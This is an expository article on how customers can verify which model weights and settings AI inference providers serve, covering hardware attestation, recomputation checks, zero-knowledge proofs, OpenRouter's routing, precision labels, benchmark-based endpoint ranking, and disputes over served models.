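The manifest identifies the weight file, but the customer still has to decide whether it is the right one. Tinfoil's *Chat models* lists "glm-5-3" as a 4-bit NVFP4 version made by Inferact rather than the publisher's own release, and "llama3-3-70b" as an FP8 version from Red Hat AI. Tinfoil's attestation proves that the server loaded those files, but it doesn't prove that the conversions preserved the models' quality.

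A customer who repeats a conversion from the original weights may get a file with a different hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that the program llama.cpp can produce slightly different 4-bit files on different machines. A verifier who tolerates these differences could miss changes to between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent of the weights. A single compiler setting removed the variation on the tested platforms, but as of September 2026 it was not the default.

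Other numerical settings are harder to read from the manifest. The example doesn't mention the precision of the KV cache, so that depends on vLLM's defaults and the model's files. The hashes fix the defaults and the files, but a customer has to study both to learn what the server will do. Tinfoil's configuration guide explains that customers who run their own services on Tinfoil can also keep the container image private. The hash would then show whether the software had changed, but not what it did.

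Attestation doesn't determine which kernels run either. vLLM still switches between them as traffic changes, and the example gives the number of GPUs but not their type.

The chat template normally comes with the model files, so the root hash covers it, and any option that replaced it would appear in the launch command. But attestation doesn't test whether the template works. For example, the version of vLLM that left the final markers out of Kimi K2's prompts would have passed every check.

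Similarly, Tinfoil advertises a 256K-token context limit for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A launch option could enforce such a limit, but the example for Gemma relies on defaults.

Tinfoil also lists built-in speculative decoding for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without naming the acceptance rule. A customer would have to look for the rule in the model's configuration and the serving code.

An unchecked router in front of the attested machine could undermine all of this. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that an ordinary router decrypts each request before forwarding it, so it can read the conversation and rewrite tool calls. Tinfoil attests its router as well. The router's code includes the list that links each model name to a repository, so Tinfoil can't change the list without changing the router's hash.

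The router accepts the latest release from each repository. If Tinfoil released a new configuration for "glm-5-3" with different weights, the router would start using it and the customer's automatic checks would still pass. The change would appear in the public log, and the router publishes the release it currently accepts for each model. A customer who needs one fixed version has to record that release and watch for changes.

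### Trust, cost, closed weights and privacy

Recomputation lets verifiers rely on their own copy of the model, whereas attestation requires trust in the companies that make the chips. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer must trust the manufacturer's signing keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets. Song also notes that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses for Claude. Cai and colleagues still prefer protected hardware to tests of replies or log probabilities.

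Recomputation and attestation catch different problems. Attestation detects any change to the weight file, including a small edit that might be indistinguishable from rounding error under recomputation. Recomputation can detect a wrong template or a sampling fault even when all the server's files are correct. A provider could offer both, since an attested server can also return the seed needed to recompute each reply.

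Neither recomputation nor attestation adds very much overhead for the provider. Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds per token to create TOPLOC's records for Llama-2-13B, and 81 milliseconds to check them. The verifier also needs hardware that can run the model, although it can check a small sample. Tinfoil's weight check makes loading from disk about 80 per cent slower but has no effect once the weights are in GPU memory. The protected hardware adds its own overhead. Tinfoil (2026) reported that the organisation Pour Demain had measured this at 33 to 38 per cent on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1, with research tools attached that inspect the model's internals. Tinfoil considers this higher than usual.

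Attestation has a clear advantage for closed models. TOPLOC and DiFR require the weights, so only the publisher or someone it trusts can run these checks. With attestation, a publisher can attest the root hash of a secret weights file, and customers can then confirm that the file stays the same. The hash alone doesn't show that the file is the advertised model. An outside auditor could test the model inside the protected machine and publish the results with the hash, which would give customers a reason to believe that it is.

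Attestation also protects privacy better. A verifier who recomputes a customer's reply needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider. Customers can keep their conversations private by checking only test prompts, but the provider might recognise those. On an attested server, the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the protected machine. The model developer Cohere offers a similar arrangement in which the software that distributes requests can't read them.

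### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a provider ran a particular calculation without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip maker, but producing the proof still takes far longer than the calculation itself. *Sable* (2026) puts an earlier system, zkLLM, at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, or about 0.4 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. Sable is at least 40 times faster by this measure, partly because of better hardware, but it doesn't yet hide the weights. Song describes FlashProve as the most efficient system available and cites a proving time 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to process the same text as input.

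Proving only a random sample of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a model with 70 billion parameters by checking five of 163 parts. One inference still took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running an integer version of the model rather than creating the proof. A customer could verify the result on an ordinary processor in 46 seconds.

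Many of these systems produce proofs for such an integer version of the model, whose replies can differ from those of the floating-point model the provider sells. Song's system checks the floating-point calculation itself and allows for rounding, which requires another threshold. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10 per cent would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

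## OpenRouter and the handling of disputes over served models

Few providers offer attestation or records that a verifier can recompute, so most buyers of open-weight models rely on the provider's own description and on the intermediary that connects them to the provider. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lists many providers under one model name, so it has to decide which endpoints are interchangeable. Its decisions now affect Hugging Face's users as well as its own customers. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* that Hugging Face had replaced its own router with OpenRouter's, which chooses among more than 80 providers.

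### How an endpoint gets its name and precision label

Each provider publishes a machine-readable list of its models, which OpenRouter checks regularly. OpenRouter's *For providers* explains that an entry can include the model's Hugging Face identifier. If the identifier matches a model that OpenRouter already sells, OpenRouter creates a hidden endpoint and runs baseline tests on it. An established provider's chat endpoint normally goes live automatically once it has a price and passes every test. The provider supplies the identifier itself, so a match doesn't prove which weights the provider loaded.

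The precision label comes from the same list. Providers can choose one of 11 values, such as "int4", "fp8" or "bf16", or leave the field empty. The older format in OpenRouter's *Provider Integration*, as of June 2026, required the precision field.

OpenRouter tests some of what providers declare. For example, it ignores a provider's statement that an endpoint supports tool calls and tests the endpoint instead. It also lists many reasons for hiding an endpoint automatically, including a surge of errors and a week without a successful reply, but a wrong precision label isn't one of them. Customers should therefore treat the label as an unverified claim by the provider.

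Even an honest label can mislead, because one value has to describe the whole model, including mixed-precision ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Default routing and the precision filter

According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, customers can list the precisions they will accept, including "unknown" for endpoints with no declared precision. Such an endpoint may well be running the publisher's exact file, since even DeepSeek's own API had no declared precision in Wu and colleagues' test.

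Without a filter, OpenRouter can send a request to any available provider, whatever its precision. OpenRouter used to weight the cheapest stable providers by the inverse square of their price, so a provider charging $1 per million tokens was nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. It now also considers speed, the delay before the first token, rate limits, reliability, and whether tool calls are well formed. Providers close to the best share most of the traffic, and OpenRouter picks one at random for each request.

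Two runs of the same experiment can therefore use different mixtures of hosts. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the logs of a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist. The split between Nebius and DeepInfra was 90 to 10 in one run of GPQA on the model QwQ-32B, and 15 to 85 in another run with the same settings.

Suppose Nebius solves 65.3 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and DeepInfra 73.9 per cent, as they did on a tool-calling test of a different model. The first mixture would average 66.2 per cent and the second 72.6 per cent. A researcher who changed the prompt between the runs might credit the new prompt with the six-point gain.

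Customers can avoid this by allowing only one provider, but their requests then fail whenever that provider is down.

### From hand-picked Exacto endpoints to a ranking

In August 2025 OpenRouter began checking whether every tool call that passed through it was valid JSON, used a tool the customer had offered, and had arguments with the declared structure. Clark (2025) used this data in *Provider Variance* to introduce Exacto, a set of selected endpoints for five models, including Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. To qualify, a provider had to be among the most accurate at tool calls, call tools about as often as other hosts did, and not appear too often on the ignore lists of customers using tools.

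Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, reported that these endpoints had scored 10 to 20 per cent higher than default routing on two tool-use benchmarks. But OpenRouter had to update the lists by hand, and customers had to add ":exacto" to the model name. In March 2026 it replaced the lists with a ranking that it recalculates about every five minutes and applies by default to requests with tools. Oliva gave these early results, where the benchmark is a set of airline customer-service tasks:

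| Model | Requests with faulty tool calls | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Down 88%, to about 1% | In line with the publisher's endpoint |
| GLM-4.7 | Down 80%, to about 1% | In line with the publisher's endpoint |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6% to 3.5% | 53% to 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Down 16% | 69% to 74% |

The error rates cover about two days of traffic after the change. Some of the improvement could have come from providers fixing their own faults, or from customers sending simpler tools that week. The benchmark is better evidence because its tasks stay the same, but it has only about 50, so the gain for gpt-oss-120b is about one task per run.

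The separate pool of endpoints no longer exists. According to OpenRouter's *Exacto variant*, adding ":exacto" to a model's name now only changes the order in which OpenRouter tries providers, and it works with any model.

The ranking can move a customer to another host mid-conversation. An agent may then lose its cached context, and its output may come partly from each of two endpoints that OpenRouter treats as interchangeable.

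### A standard set by the median host

OpenRouter also runs two benchmarks, the airline tasks and GPQA Diamond, on each endpoint of the models it has enrolled. According to *Auto Exacto*, its documentation for the ranking, OpenRouter takes the median score across hosts during roughly the first 21 days of testing a model and subtracts two standard deviations to set a limit. It moves an endpoint to the back of the queue if the endpoint's average over the past 32 days is below that limit.

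*So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) lists the scores of 32 hosts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 as of 7 September. The table shows DeepSeek, the median, and the four hosts with the lowest GPQA scores.

| Host | GPQA Diamond (%) | Airline tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Median of all 32 | 87.9 | 74.9 |
| Nebius | 75.6 | 65.3 |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3 | 58.4 |
| Sail Research | 70.8 | 75.2 |
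| OpenInference | 70.5 | 70.8 |

OpenRouter sets its limits from earlier scores. If it used these scores instead, the limits would be about 77 per cent for GPQA and 67 per cent for the airline tasks, and all four hosts would fall below at least one of them. DeepSeek's endpoint is more than six points above the median on the airline tasks, so a typical host passes easily even though it does worse than the publisher. Bad endpoints also make the test more lenient, because they increase the standard deviation. Without Nebius and DigitalOcean, the limit for the airline tasks would rise to about 71 per cent. Artificial Analysis avoids both problems by comparing endpoints with its own installation of the weights.

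All seven routes in Wu and colleagues' test scored below 75 per cent on GPQA. Most hosts on OpenRouter's board score close to 90 on the same questions, but DigitalOcean scores 75. One possible explanation for both results, though only a guess, is that Wu and colleagues ran the model with little thinking and DigitalOcean gave it little thinking whatever the customer requested. Artificial Analysis did find that the lowest-scoring endpoints for two other models produced about half as many tokens as its reference.

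The scores also leave out some endpoints that customers may reach. A provider can sell a faster version of a model as a separate "priority" tier, with its own context length and limits. OpenRouter doesn't benchmark these tiers separately but applies the standard endpoint's results to them. For open-weight models, priority endpoints can also receive default traffic.

### Penalties for poor quality and for mishandled data

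When Clark introduced Exacto, OpenRouter planned to benchmark hosts soon after each open-weight release, send them the results privately, and remove any host whose results fell outside an acceptable range until it fixed the problem. Clark didn't name any provider that OpenRouter had removed. The ranking is milder than removal because it moves a weak endpoint to the back but keeps it available.

Clark didn't believe any provider had ever reduced quality on purpose, though OpenRouter had occasionally seen quality fall as providers adjusted their software. Oliva likewise blamed tool-call parsers more than quantization, which on its own had shown no measurable effect on tool calls. Microsoft attributed Azure's low gpt-oss score to an outdated version of vLLM, which fits this view. But OpenRouter depends on these companies for what it sells, so it has a reason to judge them kindly.

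OpenRouter has been harsher and more public about privacy. In November 2026, security researchers reported evidence that some providers had suffered data breaches or broken their own data policies. They had used canary tokens, planted data that alerts its owner when someone uses it. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution, and notified customers who might be affected. It also published a list of the announcements it had received from providers.

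The difference may be partly due to the evidence. If a planted secret turns up where it shouldn't, something has clearly gone wrong, but a low benchmark score could come from heavy quantization, a parser bug or a short output limit. A provider can usually fix the last two within days.

### What a customer can show in a dispute

The provider writes the model field in a reply, so a field with the expected name proves little. The field is useful mainly as evidence against the provider, as it was for the Codex user who found "gpt-5.2" in a log.

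OpenRouter also relies on providers' own reports. If a provider selects the service tier through a request setting, OpenRouter requires each reply to state which tier handled the request, and it hides the tier's endpoint until a test reply does so. Without that statement, OpenRouter can't tell whether the provider downgraded a request. With it, OpenRouter can detect a downgrade that the provider reports, but not one where the reply names the wrong tier.

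OpenAI introduced another kind of label in 2023, a field called system_fingerprint that identifies the configuration behind a reply. Customers can tell from a new value that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights or a software update.

A seller can also put a date in a model's name without controlling which version is served under it. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) lists the snapshot of 17 October under a dated name, but DeepSeek serves that snapshot as "deepseek-flash", the name it uses for its newest Flash model. When DeepSeek next updates the model, the dated name will be wrong unless OpenRouter withdraws or redirects it.

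Some companies promise in writing not to alter the models they serve. The LessWrong post quotes Anthropic's documentation: "Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID." Anthropic also promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Cerebras says it is committed to serving "the original models for all existing endpoints, without modification".

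These promises are valuable, but it is unclear what they cover. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards two days after release and kept the name, so "configuration" presumably excludes safeguards. "Without modification" could refer to the weights alone or to everything that affects a reply. A promise in documentation may also be harder to enforce than one in a signed contract. OpenRouter's customers may also have to deal with many different terms of service on a single project, because each provider has its own and default routing can send the project's requests to many of them.

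A promise not to change a model deliberately doesn't cover accidental changes either. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Tim Hua offered odds of 100 to 1 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock would not degrade or swap a model, barring unexpected issues. Commenters then tried one prompt on Claude Opus 4.6. Some replies from Anthropic through OpenRouter contained stray words, such as "pigeons" or a word in Bulgarian, but replies from Anthropic's own API didn't. One commenter guessed that the two routes led to different types of chip. Hua replied that his bet was about deliberate changes, but accepted that the reason might not matter to a user.

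The post's author complains that AI providers have no equivalent of the US regulators that check claims about medicines and securities. General laws against misleading advertising still apply, but they are easier to use against a provider that falsely declares "bf16" while serving 8-bit weights than against one that leaves the field empty, since the second has made no statement about precision that a customer could challenge. When the label is optional and not routinely checked, a provider that discloses its precision therefore takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't.

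Proving that the statement was false would also be hard, because the tests in earlier sections can show that an endpoint's replies differ from a reference, but rarely why. A customer would do best to save the provider's name, the date, the settings and the full reply for each request, along with a copy of what the provider promised at the time.

### The arguments for silence and for disclosure

Providers have good reasons for not publishing every detail of how they serve a model. They compete on speed and price by writing their own kernels and tuning their servers, and a full description would help rivals copy that work. A list of exact software versions would also help attackers look for known vulnerabilities. Providers adjust their servers often, so a detailed description would soon be out of date, or keeping it current would slow down improvements that nobody objects to.

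These reasons are much weaker for basic facts such as precision, context length and output limits, since a competitor learns very little about a kernel from the label "fp8".

Research results can be invalid when researchers don't know exactly what they tested. Arun Jose's NeurIPS 2025 paper studied reasoning models whose written thinking was sometimes illegible. In April 2026, nostalgebraist revisited the work and found that legibility varied drastically between hosts of the same model. Jose agreed that the results had been "contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Companies with validated products have a similar problem. An education business, for example, had to repeat its safety review whenever DeepSeek changed a model.

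Customers also need the information to compare prices. The LessWrong post found that the most expensive endpoint for Llama-3.3-70B used FP8, while a cheaper one served the original BF16. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared the publisher's FP8 endpoint for GLM-5.2 with two hosts that had quantized the model to FP4. One host had a lower listed price but cost 11 per cent more per answer, and the other had the same listed price but cost 40 per cent more. The FP4 versions used 6 per cent more tokens per problem and sometimes kept writing until they reached the token limit, and the customer paid for the extra tokens. Hosts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek had trained for 4-bit weights, were much more consistent.

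This doesn't contradict Oliva's finding about quantization, because a model can write valid tool calls and still take longer to finish. Oliva had seen hosts use 30 per cent more tokens than the median on the same tasks. As of March 2026, OpenRouter reported such cases to the provider but didn't use them to rank providers.

As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the hosts that differed so much were all using FP8, so precision labels alone would not have prevented the problem in Jose's paper.
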